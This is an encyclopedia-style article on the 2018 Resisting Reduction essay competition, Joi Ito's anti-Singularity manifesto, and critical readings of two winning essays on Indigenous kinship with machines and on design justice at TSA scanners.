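# The Resisting Reduction essay competition and its winning essays

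## The manifesto, the competition and the book

The *Journal of Design and Science* (JoDS), an open-access online journal of the MIT Media Lab and the MIT Press, held the *Resisting Reduction* essay competition in 2018. The competition was open, and entrants had to respond to "Resisting Reduction: A Manifesto", an essay by Joi Ito, then the Media Lab's director. Ito attacked belief in a technological Singularity, the predicted point at which AI, growing exponentially, surpasses humans and transforms human life. He also attacked the wider pursuit of exponential growth, and thought the Singularity was only its latest form. Ten essays won $10,000 each. The best known are "Making Kin with the Machines", which draws on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, and Sasha Costanza-Chock's "Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination".

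"Reduction" here means treating a complex system as if a single measure or computer model captured it. Ito objects to people oversimplifying a society or an ecosystem and then trying to manage it according to the simplified version. He does not object to simplification itself, and grants that explaining complicated things simply is one of the main drivers of science.

### The manifesto's argument

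Ito had long intended to write something against the Singularity. In *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, the blog post in which he republished the manifesto, he says he was prompted partly by the literary agent John Brockman. In 2017 Brockman invited him to read and discuss *The Human Use of Human Beings* by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of feedback and control in machines and living things). The Media Lab dates Ito's *Resisting Reduction* (2017) to 14 November, but the essay was online by 31 October, when Boing Boing's *Resisting Reduction Manifesto* (2017) summarised it.

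The essay begins with photosynthesis, in which plants turn water, carbon dioxide and sunlight into oxygen and glucose. Other processes turn those molecules into new ones, which further processes use in turn. Scientists often call such molecules "currencies", because cells in effect trade them. Ito points out that cells have no exchange where they can convert one currency into any other, and no master currency. Each molecule is useful only to certain processes. When one becomes abundant, organisms evolve that can live on it, and over billions of years this has produced self-regulating systems. The temperatures of the body and the Earth, for example, stay roughly steady while the parts of each system keep changing.

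Ito argues that human civilisation runs mainly on two currencies, money and power, which people mostly try to accumulate. He thinks this makes it much simpler than an ecosystem and also more fragile, because it lacks the many feedback loops that would check any one process. In his view, companies and institutions lose sight of their purpose and pursue financial growth. A healthy cell regulates its growth according to its surroundings, and will even destroy itself if it strays into an organ where it does not belong. Ito thinks that large for-profit corporations behave like cancer cells, which grow and spread whatever their function or surroundings.

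Ito connects companies to AI through Wiener, who called corporations machines of flesh and blood and automation machines of metal. Ito adds "machines of bits", his term for the giant companies of Silicon Valley. He writes that many of the people who build and run them believe in a new religion. They have grown rich as computers solved supposedly impossible problems, so they conclude that the whole world is knowable and that a computer can simulate it. Their success strengthens this belief, which leads to more investment, in a positive feedback loop with very little negative feedback to damp it. Some believers expect AI to merge with human brains and bring "amortality", a life that ageing does not end. Ito replies that corporations already persist for as long as they are solvent and are more than the sum of their parts, yet they have not solved the world's problems. In his view, more computation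 gives people more computing power but does not make them more intelligent.

He also has a quantitative objection, about the shape of growth curves. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. Ito gives no equation, but the standard one for an S-curve, the logistic, makes the point exactly:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the size of whatever is growing, $r$ its initial growth rate and $K$ the ceiling. While $x$ is small compared with $K$, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is practically $dx/dt = rx$, which is exponential growth. As $x$ approaches $K$ the bracket falls to zero and growth stops. Somebody who has only early data can estimate $r$ quite well and learns almost nothing about $K$. Most people outside what Ito calls the Singularity bubble expect the S-curve, he writes: even pandemics run their course, though they may leave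 the world in a different state. (A footnote of his places the Singularity at a vertical asymptote of the exponential curve. That is a slip. An exponential is finite at every finite time, and only faster growth, such as $dx/dt = x^2$, goes vertical.)

Ito doesn't name any believers in the Singularity or examine anyone's actual argument for it, so the reader has only his word for what "Singularitarians" think. Showing that growth will level off also doesn't establish at what level. If $K$ were far above human ability, the curve would be S-shaped, but AI would still surpass humans and transform human life.

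Two historical cases support the charge that over-simple science does harm when people apply it to society. After the psychologist B. F. Skinner described how reinforcement shapes behaviour, educators designed schooling around his theories. Many schools still rely on drill and practice, although researchers now know that such methods work only for a narrow range of learning. The eugenics movement badly misunderstood the role of genes in society, and it helped fuel the Nazi genocide by giving scientific cover to the idea that people could fix humanity by controlling natural selection. The second case is far graver, but in both, people acted on a partial theory as if it were complete.

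Ito then turns to what people should do instead, and the essayists took most of their vocabulary from this half of the manifesto. Wiener's early work belongs to what is now called first-order cybernetics, in which a scientist watches a system from outside to work out how it behaves, and an engineer uses that knowledge to control it. Second-order cybernetics treats the observer as part of the system. Ito quotes the designer Kevin Slavin: "You're Not Stuck In Traffic—You Are Traffic." The distinction matters to Ito because problems such as climate change, poverty, chronic disease and terrorism often arise from the tools that people used on earlier problems, including endless increases in productivity. More resources and tighter control may therefore add to the cause.

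If designers are always inside the system, "artificial intelligence" is a misleading name, since it suggests a separate mind with its own goals and methods. Ito proposes **extended intelligence**, the system that humans and machines form together. He calls the work of shaping such a system **participant design**, meaning design by people who know they are part of what they are changing, and his slogan for it is "Humility over Control". The aim is **flourishing**, which he defines as a measure of "vigor and health rather than scale or power". A flourishing system adapts creatively, recovers from shocks and uses its resources in interesting ways. Ito gives no units for flourishing and no method for ranking two systems by it. This is probably deliberate, given his opinion of master currencies, but it leaves designers with little to check a design against.

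The last step of the argument draws on the systems scientist Donella Meadows, who ranked the places to intervene in a complex system. She found that changing a system's parameters does little, changing its rules does somewhat more, and changing its goals, or the paradigm that produces them, has the most leverage. Ito takes this to mean intervening in culture. He compares a good intervention to a piece of music, which can move people in ways nobody programmed and still hold together, and he points out that songs tend to outlast laws. He sees hope in the junior high school students in Japan who asked him what happiness means when he challenged them about the environment. He also sees it in the engineers' association IEEE, which was drafting AI design guidelines around human wellbeing instead of economic impact, and in the priests of the Ise Shrine, who have rebuilt it every twenty years for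 1,300 years. He notes that the "whole earth" movement of the 1960s and 1970s tried to change culture in this way and that consumerism came back, but he hopes and believes that a new awakening would go better.

### The competition

From the start, Ito and the MIT Press treated the manifesto as the first phase of a publishing experiment. In the second phase, JoDS would publish a version that took account of readers' comments, along with essays by others. In the third, the Press would print "a revised and edited selection" of the contributions. The journal's third issue came out in February 2018 with the first replies. MIT Media Lab's *JoDS Issue 3* lists seven contributors: Media Lab co-founder Nicholas Negroponte, Stewart Brand, Jennifer Pahlka, John Palfrey, Pip Mothersill, Anjali Sastry and Nicky Case. The call for essays came out with that issue, in MIT Media Lab's *Resisting Reduction*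 announcement.

Anyone could enter the competition and write on any subject. On his blog, Ito (2018) asked for proposals in English of at most 300 words, due on 2 March 2018, that offered a new perspective and engaged with both the manifesto and the third issue. Semi-finalists would hear on 2 April and have until 1 June to write an essay of 3,000 to 5,000 words. More than 260 people entered. After double-blind review, in which neither authors nor reviewers know the others' names, the judges awarded all ten available prizes. The winning essays went online in July under a Creative Commons licence.

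The money came from the Media Lab and from a fund of the Press for open-access and experimental publishing, as MIT News' *Reveling in a complex, unknowable future* reported. Ito had conceived the contest together with Amy Brand, the director of the Press, and the journal's own editorial board made the selection. So the entrants were answering an essay by the head of the laboratory that helped to pay the prizes. That could have produced ten polite elaborations, and the call did ask for essays "in conversation with" the manifesto, but nothing in the criteria required agreement. MIT News named these winners:

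- Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite: "Making Kin with the Machines"
- Sasha Costanza-Chock: "Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination"
- Snoweria Zhang: "The Wicked Queen's Smart Mirror"
- Gary Zhexi Zhang: "Systems Seduction: The Aesthetics of Decentralization"
- Vafa Ghazavi: "Systems Justice"
- Kat Holmes and Molly McCue: "Myth and the Making of AI"
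- Nicky Case: "How to Become a Centaur"
- Jaclyn Sawyer: "What Social Work Got Right and Why It Is Needed for Our [Technology] Evolution"
- Cathryn Klusmeier: "Resisting Reduction: The Fluid Boundaries of Non-Communicable Disease"
- Heidi Therese Dangelmaier: "The Truth Will Set Us Free: A Paradigm to End Reductionism According to Girls"

Costanza-Chock taught civic media at MIT, Sawyer ran data services for a charity that houses homeless people, and Klusmeier, who had recently finished a master's degree in medical anthropology, was fishing commercially for salmon in Alaska.

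Case's "How to Become a Centaur" had already appeared in the third issue of JoDS before proposals closed, so it was among the essays that entrants had to engage with. Neither the Media Lab nor MIT News explains how it then came to win. The rules did not exclude published work, so Case may have entered it, or the editors may equally have added it to the list of winners. Double-blind review could have done little to hide who wrote it, because it was already online under Case's name.

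### Two books

The Press announced a printed volume for spring 2019, *Resisting Reduction: Designing Our Complex Future with Machines*, to follow the online essays. The 224-page paperback, edited by Ito, was to contain the manifesto and nine responses. The bookseller Schweitzer lists every competition winner except Dangelmaier among the contributors to Ito's *Resisting Reduction* (2020), with Case listed in the same way as the others. This accounts for the nine responses.

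The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that Ito resigned as director of the MIT Media Lab and as a professor on 7 September 2019, a day after the *New Yorker* reported that the lab had deeper fundraising ties to the financier Jeffrey Epstein than it had acknowledged and had tried to conceal their extent. In a later statement, Ito (2026) expressed regret and wrote that the law firm that investigated for MIT had confirmed that senior administrators approved the donations and that he had broken no law or policy.

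A library copy and second-hand listings make it very likely that the Press printed the first volume and that at least some copies reached buyers. The library of LASALLE College of the Arts in Singapore holds one copy of Ito's *Resisting Reduction* (2019) in its product design collection, with a shelf mark and the status "available". Second-hand dealers also offer copies, listed as by Arista, Case and colleagues, although dealers' descriptions are partly boilerplate. One of these copies is described as having the ink mark that publishers put on unsold stock when they clear it cheaply. Booksellers' publication dates are weaker evidence, and they conflict. The Paris bookshop Eyrolles gives 23 September 2019, barely two weeks after the resignation, while Schweitzer gives 4 February 2020. Neither date proves that the book existed, because booksellers take such dates from publishers' advance data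 and often don't update them when plans change. The German bookseller Lehmanns lists the book as out of print, with no new edition.

A second book, *Against Reduction: Designing a Human Future with Machines* (Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2021), came out on 5 October 2021, according to Penguin Random House's page for it. Its title page credits the ten essayists jointly and names no editor. Kate Darling, a researcher on robot ethics at the Media Lab, wrote the introduction. The book has seven of the ten prize essays. It leaves out Dangelmaier's, as the first volume did, and also Case's and Holmes and McCue's, which the first volume included. Some of the titles changed too. Ghazavi's "Systems Justice" gained "AI, and the Moral Imagination", and Klusmeier's essay lost the words "Resisting Reduction".

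The Press gives no reason for the new title or the shorter contents in its descriptions of the two books, and Ito does not mention either volume in his 2026 statement. The timing suggests a likely explanation for the change involving the editor's name. It explains the three missing essays much less well, since the 2017 plan was to print a selection, and MIT News reported in 2018 that the winners still faced peer review and revision.

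The Press changed how it presented the project between the two books. Its text for the first emphasized Ito and his attack on Silicon Valley's "groupthink", and presented the other contributions as variations on his argument. In its description of the second, *Against Reduction*, by Arista and colleagues, the Press credits a "widely read manifesto by Joi Ito" as the inspiration but starts from a milder position, which Ito had conceded in passing. The Press says that people need not always resist reduction, because simplifying helps them interpret complicated situations, and that the skill lies in knowing when to simplify.

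The appendix to Arista and colleagues' book reprints the manifesto. The table of contents lists it only as "Appendix", starting on page 141 after the last essay, but a library catalogue entry identifies it as "Resisting Reduction: A Manifesto", with the opening paragraph about nature's currencies intact. The same entry credits the chapter to the ten essayists and leaves Ito out.

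## "Making Kin with the Machines"

Ito asked designers to think of themselves as parts of a larger system. Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) object in *Making Kin with the Machines* that he still put human beings at the centre of that system. Jason Edward Lewis, who is Hawaiian and Samoan, is a professor of computation arts at Concordia University in Montreal. His co-authors are the Hawaiian historian Noelani Arista, the Plains Cree artist Archer Pechawis and the Lakota artist Suzanne Kite.

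"Making Kin with the Machines" argues that the manifesto rests on a "stubborn Enlightenment conceit", the idea that people should give priority to human flourishing. It calls extended intelligence, Ito's name for the joint system of humans and machines, "doggedly narrow". The essay proposes extending the **circle of relationships** instead, meaning the network of human and non-human kin to whom a person owes respect and reciprocity. Many Indigenous peoples count animals, plants, wind and rocks among their kin. The essay would add machines, including robot dogs, the background programs of a computer network, and both weak and strong AI.

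"Making Kin with the Machines" takes its account of respect from the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., for whom respect means that people discipline themselves to act responsibly toward other forms of life and seek covenants with them on terms agreeable to both. The covenant is much harder to apply to a machine than the self-discipline, which humans can manage alone, because it needs a partner that can agree to something.

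### Does Ito centre the human?

"Making Kin with the Machines" takes its clearest evidence from Ito's praise for the IEEE's plan to write AI guidelines "around human well-being", ending the quotation there and adding its own emphasis. In the manifesto, though, Ito was contrasting wellbeing with economic impact, not humans with non-humans. In the next sentences he praises conservationists who protect nature by supporting indigenous people, and the Ise priests for celebrating nature's cycles. The phrase "human flourishing" does not appear in the first version of the manifesto. Ito defines flourishing for systems, and in his last line he hopes that people can flourish "in harmony with Nature". The Council on Extended Intelligence, which MIT and the IEEE's standards body founded together, likewise asks for measures of prosperity that put "people and the planet over profit and productivity".

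So the charge fails as stated, but a narrower version holds. Ito's concern extends to the ecosystem but not to machines. He writes that machines will "augment" individual humans and, more importantly, whole complex systems. He grants that intelligent machines have goals unlike ours but never asks whether anyone might owe them anything. A Wired article, excerpted in MIT Media Lab's *A plea for AI that serves humanity*, described extended intelligence as a way to think of AI as a tool for the good of the many. Whether that is a fault depends on whether people have any reason to treat a machine as more than a tool. In their first-person parts of "Making Kin with the Machines", Arista, Pechawis and Kite give different reasons for doing so.

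### Arista: power and balance

Arista begins with a pun, writing AI as ʻĀIna to make *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land. She suggests that people treat AI as they would anything that nourishes them. Her suggestion draws on the story of Hāloa, the stillborn child of Wākea, the sky, and his daughter Hoʻohōkūikalani, who generated the stars. Kalo, or taro, the main food of Hawaiians, grew from his buried body. A second child took his name, and the care between the brothers has fed their people ever since. Hawaiians still refrain from arguing when poi, a food pounded from kalo, is on the table.

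The standard for such relationships is *pono*, which Arista translates as correct, harmonious, balanced and beneficial. She calls it an index that is hard to reduce to "a measure of one", because it covers the health of both land and people over several generations. In her view, Hawaiians already judge right conduct by what Ito calls flourishing.

Arista then applies *pono* to *mana*, a word for power, life force and prestige. People now imagine AI as a tool or slave that adds to the mana and wealth of its developers. She thinks this one-sided arrangement upsets the balance between people and AI and among people, and threatens the earth's capacity to sustain them.

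This argument doesn't depend on whether a machine has a mind, since anyone can ask who gains and who loses power through an AI system. The comparison with kalo is weaker. People regard kalo as kin because it has fed them for generations, and an AI that mainly enriches its developer has done nothing comparable. The story therefore supports reforming the industry better than it supports calling the industry's current products kin.

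Arista also describes how hard it is to pass on a concept like *aloha*. In 2015 she began posting one word a day to a Facebook group to show that *aloha* means more than "love, hello and goodbye". Definitions were not enough, so she added songs, chants and hula, and asked readers to correct her mistakes. She compares this to training an audience. Her experience suggests that written definitions alone would not convey *aloha* to a machine either.

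### Pechawis: a place in the family

Pechawis works from the Cree idea of *wahkohtowin*, kinship within and beyond the immediate family. The Plains Cree language sorts everything into animate and inanimate, and neither category is better than the other. A record player is animate, while a record or a radio is not, and certain toys become animate while a child plays with them. Everything in both categories has a place in the circle of kinship.

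He assumes strong AI, meaning machines that have conscious experience, and acknowledges that he is borrowing from science fiction. When he asked the Cree language keeper Keith Goulet whether people would accept such machines as kin, Goulet immediately gave the forms of address: *nisîmis* for an AI that is a younger sibling and *nimis* for one that is an older sister. Goulet said he would accept one himself, but not on the same terms as a human relative, just as he would not treat a baby giraffe as he treats his baby grandchild. He also thought that many Cree people would flatly refuse.

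In early 2018, Pechawis had raised the idea at a dinner party of mostly Native friends from several nations, and most of them opposed it, some vehemently. To his credit, he reports this even though it counts against his case. One dinner party isn't a survey, but the opposition there shows that the essay can't be read as a statement of what Indigenous people in general believe.

He fears "anonymous hyper-intelligences working for governments and corporations" more than a rogue machine that sets out to destroy humanity. He worries that they would act on the values that fostered genocide against Indigenous people, with even less public accountability than their makers have. He proposes that Indigenous people build AI themselves, in programming languages grounded in their own ways of understanding. But he acknowledges that they would build only a tiny fraction of the world's AI, since they make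 up about 5% of the population of Canada and 2% of that of the United States. He therefore also proposes offering hospitality to self-aware AIs, which could learn Cree, take part in cultural life and perhaps even be invited to sacred ceremonies.

The second remedy depends on the machine having some freedom to act on what it learns. A ceremony will not change what a government or company does with a system it fully controls, and Pechawis worries most about such systems.

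### Kite: stones and spirits

Kite argues that people must accept a non-human entity as a being before they can have a relationship with it, and that an outlook that allows people to enslave even one object protects no entity from enslavement. Kite's model is the *huŋká*, a Lakota ceremony for making relatives. The ceremony joins only humans, but Kite takes from it the principle of reciprocity, under which whoever wants the relationship must provide feasts and presents, and should give away all their possessions.

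In Lakota cosmology, breath and spirit come from a powerful entity called Tákuškaŋškaŋ. Humans can see spirits, draw them out and even bribe them, but cannot create them. This rules out two familiar stories about AI, in which a machine wakes up by itself or its inventor gives it life. A machine may still have a spirit if something other than a human gave it one.

Kite's grandfather, Standing Cloud, speaks of stones as ancestors that see, know and want to help people. AI is made of code and materials from the earth, so a relationship with AI is also a relationship with stones and the mines they came from. Kite then calls it irrelevant which entities are intelligent enough to deserve relationships.

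Kite's argument is the only part of the essay that no discovery about machine consciousness could undermine. But it doesn't distinguish AI from other things that contain mined metal, such as a bicycle. "Making Kin with the Machines" accepts this, since it quotes a story by the Ojibway writer Drew Hayden Taylor in which a bed and a bike are conscious. In the Lakota world that Kite describes, weapons also have an inner life, so having a spirit evidently does not make a thing harmless. In practice, the argument mostly adds a duty that extends back along the supply chain.

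### Where the three pull apart

Arista, Pechawis and Kite give different grounds for treating machines as kin. By Arista's account, for example, a company's chatbot is out of balance if its power flows only to the company. Pechawis mainly welcomes self-aware machines, and the chatbot may not be one. By Kite's account, people are already in a relationship with the chatbot through its metals, however intelligent it is. Pechawis also wonders whether an AI that becomes self-aware automatically gains a spirit, but in the cosmology Kite describes, nothing can give itself one.

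Lewis and colleagues acknowledge these differences, writing that no single Indigenous epistemology exists and that none of them speaks for a particular community. They also do not know whether frameworks rooted in particular places can "scale" into general guidelines for relationships with AI. Their doubt seems right, because if knowledge belongs to a territory, as they maintain, a universal rule drawn from it would lose much of what made it knowledge. The three parts share one negative claim, that being human is not what earns a thing respect, but an engineer could not decide what to build from that claim alone.

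### Tool or kin

One of Pechawis's guests later explained the opposition by email, saying that AI has so far advanced as an "exploitative, capitalist technology" and that this does not bode well for making it kin. Pechawis calls the concern valid and answers that people should imagine these relationships out of love and not fear. This barely addresses the concern. A company would welcome customers who regarded its product as a relative, and calling AI "kin" does not protect them from exploitation. Arista has a better answer, because by her standard exploitation shows that a relationship has gone wrong.

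Niigaan Sinclair, an Anishinaabe columnist, makes a related charge in *AI poses threat to Indigenous culture, knowledge, creativity* (2026), calling AI "basically theft" because it uses people's ideas and creations without their consent. This objection is to how companies make AI, so someone could accept it and still believe that machines can be kin. But it bears heavily on Pechawis's plan to teach AI Indigenous languages and ceremonies.

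The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had made the opposite case in a 2010 chapter titled *Robots Should Be Slaves*. By "slave" she meant a servant that somebody owns, and she was not excusing human slavery. She argued that people should answer for what robots do because people design them, own them and determine their goals. In her view, treating a robot as a person takes time and resources from real people and lets its owner shift responsibility onto the machine.

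Both sides fear dehumanisation but disagree about its cause. Bryson thinks it comes from giving machines the standing of persons. Lewis and his co-authors think it comes from the habit of mastery, which they say "debases every human relation it touches", and they write as members of peoples whom scientists and preachers once declared non-human. Whether ordering a machine about makes people treat each other worse is an empirical question, and the essay's only evidence is the analogy with slavery. Bryson has the stronger position on responsibility. Pechawis fears powerful AI that nobody can hold to account, and a clear rule that the owner is liable would help more with that than a kinship term. Such a rule is compatible with kinship, though, since families also hold people responsible for the relatives in their care.

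In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and design researcher Jelle van Dijk object to the whole discussion of robot rights. They hold that robots are not the kind of being that can be granted or denied rights. In their view, robots are artefacts through which people act on one another, whereas a person is a living body among other people. Debating what robots deserve therefore distracts from the people AI already harms through biased systems, badly paid hidden labour and loss of privacy.

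"Making Kin with the Machines" largely escapes this criticism because it never calls for robot rights. It asks what humans should do, and Kite's answer directs attention to mines, where human welfare is at stake. But Birhane and van Dijk could fairly reply that a person can care about mines and miners without any theory of machine spirits. Kite's reasoning adds something only for readers who think the stones matter too.

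### Ito's column

Ito published a column in Wired that reads in places like a concession. An abridged repost, Green Shinto's *Robot animism* (2019), dates the column to 30 July 2018, two weeks after the essay went online. In the full text, MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, Ito calls the Western concept of humanity limited and asks whether people have the right to exploit animals, tools or robots simply because they are human. He wants respect for "all things" to replace a purely human-centred outlook. He goes further than the essay when he writes that people need to start working out what rights, if any, robots deserve and how to enforce them.

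The column never mentions the essay or its authors, so it may not be a reply. Ito credits the idea to his own Shinto beliefs and to a Japanese professor who argued at a meeting in the late 1980s that Shinto had made it easier for Japan to accept robots. (Ito also calls Shinto Japan's official national religion, but Japan has had no state religion since the 1940s.) He keeps the term "extended intelligence" and withdraws nothing from the manifesto. Still, within two weeks of the essay, he was publicly defending much of what "Making Kin with the Machines" said he lacked.

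Ito also reports his friends' objection that comparing robots with slaves may demean enslaved people and their descendants, which applies to the essay too. He answers that concern only for human rights helped to cause the environmental crisis. To show that people feel for machines, he cites a US military officer who stopped a mine-clearing test of a legged robot because he thought it inhumane. The case is good evidence of sympathy for robots, but not of Ito's other suggestion, that cruelty to robots spreads to people.

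### From kinship to a research programme

The essay led to workshops in 2019 and, in 2020, to a long position paper on Indigenous protocol and AI that explored a range of Indigenous approaches to design. Arista and Kite were among the paper's many authors. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, which produced it, asked questions such as how AI could contribute to the flourishing "of all humans and non-humans".

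Its much larger successor, Abundant Intelligences, runs from March 2023 to February 2029 under Lewis and the Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga. The programme lists 48 investigators and collaborators at 13 universities and research institutes and 8 community organisations in Canada, the United States and New Zealand. According to *Indigenous-Led AI*, a page from the Canadian research council SSHRC, the main grant is more than $22 million. Costanza-Chock's winning essay called for AI that supports Indigenous knowledge, which this programme is trying to build.

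The programme's theory turns kinship into a claim about intelligence. Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024), in *Abundant intelligences*, criticise the definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who equate intelligence with an agent's general ability to achieve goals in many environments. Legg and Hutter's formula for it is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

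Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ an environment, $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ the reward the agent can expect there, and $K(\mu)$ the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The result is a single number assigned to the agent alone. Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez reply that intelligence arises among people, cultures and places, and that communities decide what counts as acting intelligently. The formula supports their objection more than they claim, because the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ shrinks exponentially with complexity, so any one environment as intricate as a human community counts for almost nothing. They also trace the definition to a 1994 statement on intelligence that asserted IQ differences between racial groups. That history is a good reason to examine the definition closely, but it doesn't show that it is wrong.

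Local groups called pods do most of the work. The one in Hawaiʻi took up Arista's pun and is developing AI for soil health. Existing farm software is mostly designed to raise yields. The pod wants to combine soil science with the landscape history preserved in Hawaiian cultural practices, so that its software can advise on a reciprocal relationship with the soil. A pod in New Zealand is working on Māori language, health and genealogical data. Another, at Bard College in New York State, is exploring wearable devices and art that people make from their dreams using AI.

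In the Hawaiian project the kin is the soil, and the AI has become a decision-support tool. The 2024 paper makes the same shift. It repeats the essay's lines about dialogue with non-human kin, but it also calls AI systems "tools", proposes keeping humans "in-the-loop" to guide their training, and aims for methods that "prioritize human well-being, equality, and justice". In 2018 Lewis and his co-authors criticised Ito for using almost the same words. Perhaps grant applications encourage such language. It is at least as likely that people who have to build something for a community find its members' needs a more practical guide than the machine's standing.

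Control over data has also replaced much of Pechawis's hospitality towards AI. He thought it would be "trivial" for an advanced AI to learn Indigenous languages. By 2024, Lewis and colleagues were treating the scarcity of data in endangered languages as a research problem. They also reported that many communities were reluctant to share their knowledge with universities and companies at all. The programme follows principles under which communities own and control their data. It also admits that Indigenous knowledge and computing may prove too difficult to combine.

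In The Eastern Door's *Making space for Indigenous AI*, Lewis gives a practical answer to people who would rather refuse AI. "We're not boosters," he says, and he accepts that others disagree. But he thinks AI will come anyway, and that ignoring it would turn out very badly for Indigenous people. This answers the dinner guest more directly than the essay does, and it doesn't depend on any view about kinship.

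The most visible result so far is art. From October 2025 to January 2026, the Hess Gallery at the University of Lethbridge in Alberta held the exhibition *Abundant Memory, Relational Intelligence*, which showed two years of work by nine artists, including virtual environments, quillwork, games and sound pieces. Amethyst First Rider and Leroy Little Bear lead the pod that produced it, and there were five pods by then. The essay's second paragraph quotes Little Bear, a Blackfoot philosopher, comparing the human brain to a radio stuck on one station.

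On 16 and 17 July 2026 the programme and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, held their second Indigenous AI Gathering. Mila's *Building on Year One* (2026) reports more than 45 speakers, over 230 people attending in person and over 600 watching online. Nichols (2026), in *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*, describes the gathering's theme as building AI without extracting data. Two projects won the closing competition. LandLens helps Indigenous nations assess proposed developments by making decades of data on cumulative impacts easier to use, and SAI Cheese for Health gives advice on dental care. Both came out of a separate seven-week training course, Indigenous Pathfinders in AI, so they are better evidence that the field is growing than of what the grant has paid for. Abundant Intelligences planned to concentrate on imagining future systems until February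 2027 and to do most of the technical work in the following two years.

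## "Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination"

Lewis and his co-authors faulted Ito for not including machines among the beings that deserve respect. *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* (Costanza-Chock, 2018) is about people whom designers leave out, and it begins in an airport security queue.

### Two buttons

In June 2017 Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and transgender, was flying home to Boston from a conference in Detroit. Passengers at American airports step into a scanner that uses millimetre waves to find objects under clothing. At that time an officer first had to press a button for "male" or "female". The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, confirms in *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming* that officers chose based on how the traveller looked. The software then compared the body with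 a norm for the chosen sex and highlighted any part that differed too much.

The software flags Costanza-Chock whichever button the officer presses, at the chest for "male" and at the groin for "female". On this trip it flagged the groin. A flag leads to a hand search, which an officer of the traveller's own sex is supposed to carry out. A male officer called out "I'll do it!" and strode over, but a female officer stopped him and asked which of them Costanza-Chock preferred. The honest answer, "neither", was not acceptable. The female officer did the search, grimacing, in front of the queue.

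The officer at the Detroit checkpoint has two buttons, the software has two norms, and the search rule has two kinds of officer. Because no step has a third option, the later steps cannot correct the first. Ito described reduction mainly as a belief held by powerful people in Silicon Valley, but nobody at the checkpoint needs to hold that belief for reduction to happen, since even a considerate officer can choose only between the two buttons.

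Other travellers report similar treatment. Lambda Legal, a civil rights organisation, describes how officers in Orlando flagged Shadi Petosky's crotch as an "anomaly" and told her she was male and had to be scanned as male. DREDF, a disability rights group, filed claims for a disabled transgender couple. One of them, Mr Rocha, alleges that officers at Dulles airport argued in front of other passengers over who would pat him down.

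Costanza-Chock's account of how the software got its norms is less well supported. The essay mentions a dataset labelled by "a small army of clickworkers", but the footnote gives only two scholars' surnames. TSA will not disclose how the software detects anomalies, according to Advocates for Trans Equality's *Know Your Rights*. Engineers may have set the thresholds by hand, without machine learning. The argument about reduction would still hold, since a handwritten rule can just as easily allow only two sexes, but this possibility makes the scanner a less direct warning about AI.

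### What TSA changed, and changed back

On 31 March 2022 TSA (2022) announced that it would replace the gender-based software and had received $18.6 million to do so. It had already stopped considering gender when checking identity documents, and it was adding an "X" marker to applications for PreCheck, its expedited screening programme. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that a single "scan" button would replace the two gender-based buttons. *Aviation Security*, a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the new software was on scanners at about 340 airports by June 2023.

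TSA states in *transgender passengers* that false alarms fell by 50%. It also told GAO that about 27% of passengers at about 20 selected airports received a pat-down with the updated machines, compared with about 52% in fiscal year 2022. That comparison is rough, since the selected airports may not be typical. A bigger problem is that these figures are averages over all passengers, and transgender travellers are such a small share that the average could halve while their own rate stayed the same. GAO found in 2022 that TSA had no data on whether it referred transgender, disabled or religiously dressed passengers for extra screening more often than others. TSA has since revised its data form, but the only examples GAO's summary gives of what officers record about a passenger are head coverings and wheelchairs. It is therefore unclear whether Costanza-Chock would now get through screening without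 an alarm.

The rules for officers, by contrast, became more restrictive. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order recognising two unchangeable sexes, and on 7 February TSA barred transgender officers from doing pat-downs. Danielle Mittereder, a transgender officer at Dulles, is suing over the ban. In her *First Amended Complaint* (Mittereder, 2026), she quotes a TSA document that bases pat-downs on the "biological sex" of both traveller and officer, and alleges that TSA also forbade "Gender X" on its forms.

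In practice, officers cannot know a traveller's biological sex. Internal documents described in the Associated Press' *Lawsuit challenges TSA's ban on transgender officers conducting pat-downs* (2025) instruct them to go by appearance or, if the traveller corrects them, by the traveller's "declared sex". If a traveller claims to be neither male nor female, the officer must reply that an officer of the same sex has to do the search. This reply does not tell the traveller who will search them.

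The court refused to dismiss Mittereder's case on 26 March 2026 and set a 6 November hearing on both sides' requests for summary judgment. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mittereder v. Noem* showed no ruling by mid-November. Identity documents with an "X" remain valid for travel, and Transgender Law Center's *Traveling While Trans* (2026) reports no recent TSA instruction to scrutinise gender markers. But Human Rights Campaign's *Passports & Travel* (2026) reports that trans travellers have faced more scrutiny at airports and borders.

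According to Associated Press and Mittereder, the 2025 policy does not change the scanner software. The scanner apparently no longer requires a traveller's sex as an input, but the officer still needs to know it. This is consistent with Ito's argument, which follows Meadows, that replacing one part of a system does little if the idea that governs it stays in place.

### Blaming profit alone

Costanza-Chock shares Ito's worry that AI serves efficiency and profit, but adds that blaming the ecological crisis on capitalism "alone" is a reduction too. Class, race and gender work as interlocking systems, and people live under all of them at once.

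The essay's correction of Ito is slightly unfair, because he named power alongside money as the currency of civilisation. Its evidence is also only about discrimination, not ecology. But the scanner example supports the wider claim rather well. Nobody profits when a machine flags a harmless passenger, and every false alarm takes up the time of a public agency's officers. The designers' assumption that there are two kinds of body explains the scanner's two buttons better than greed does.

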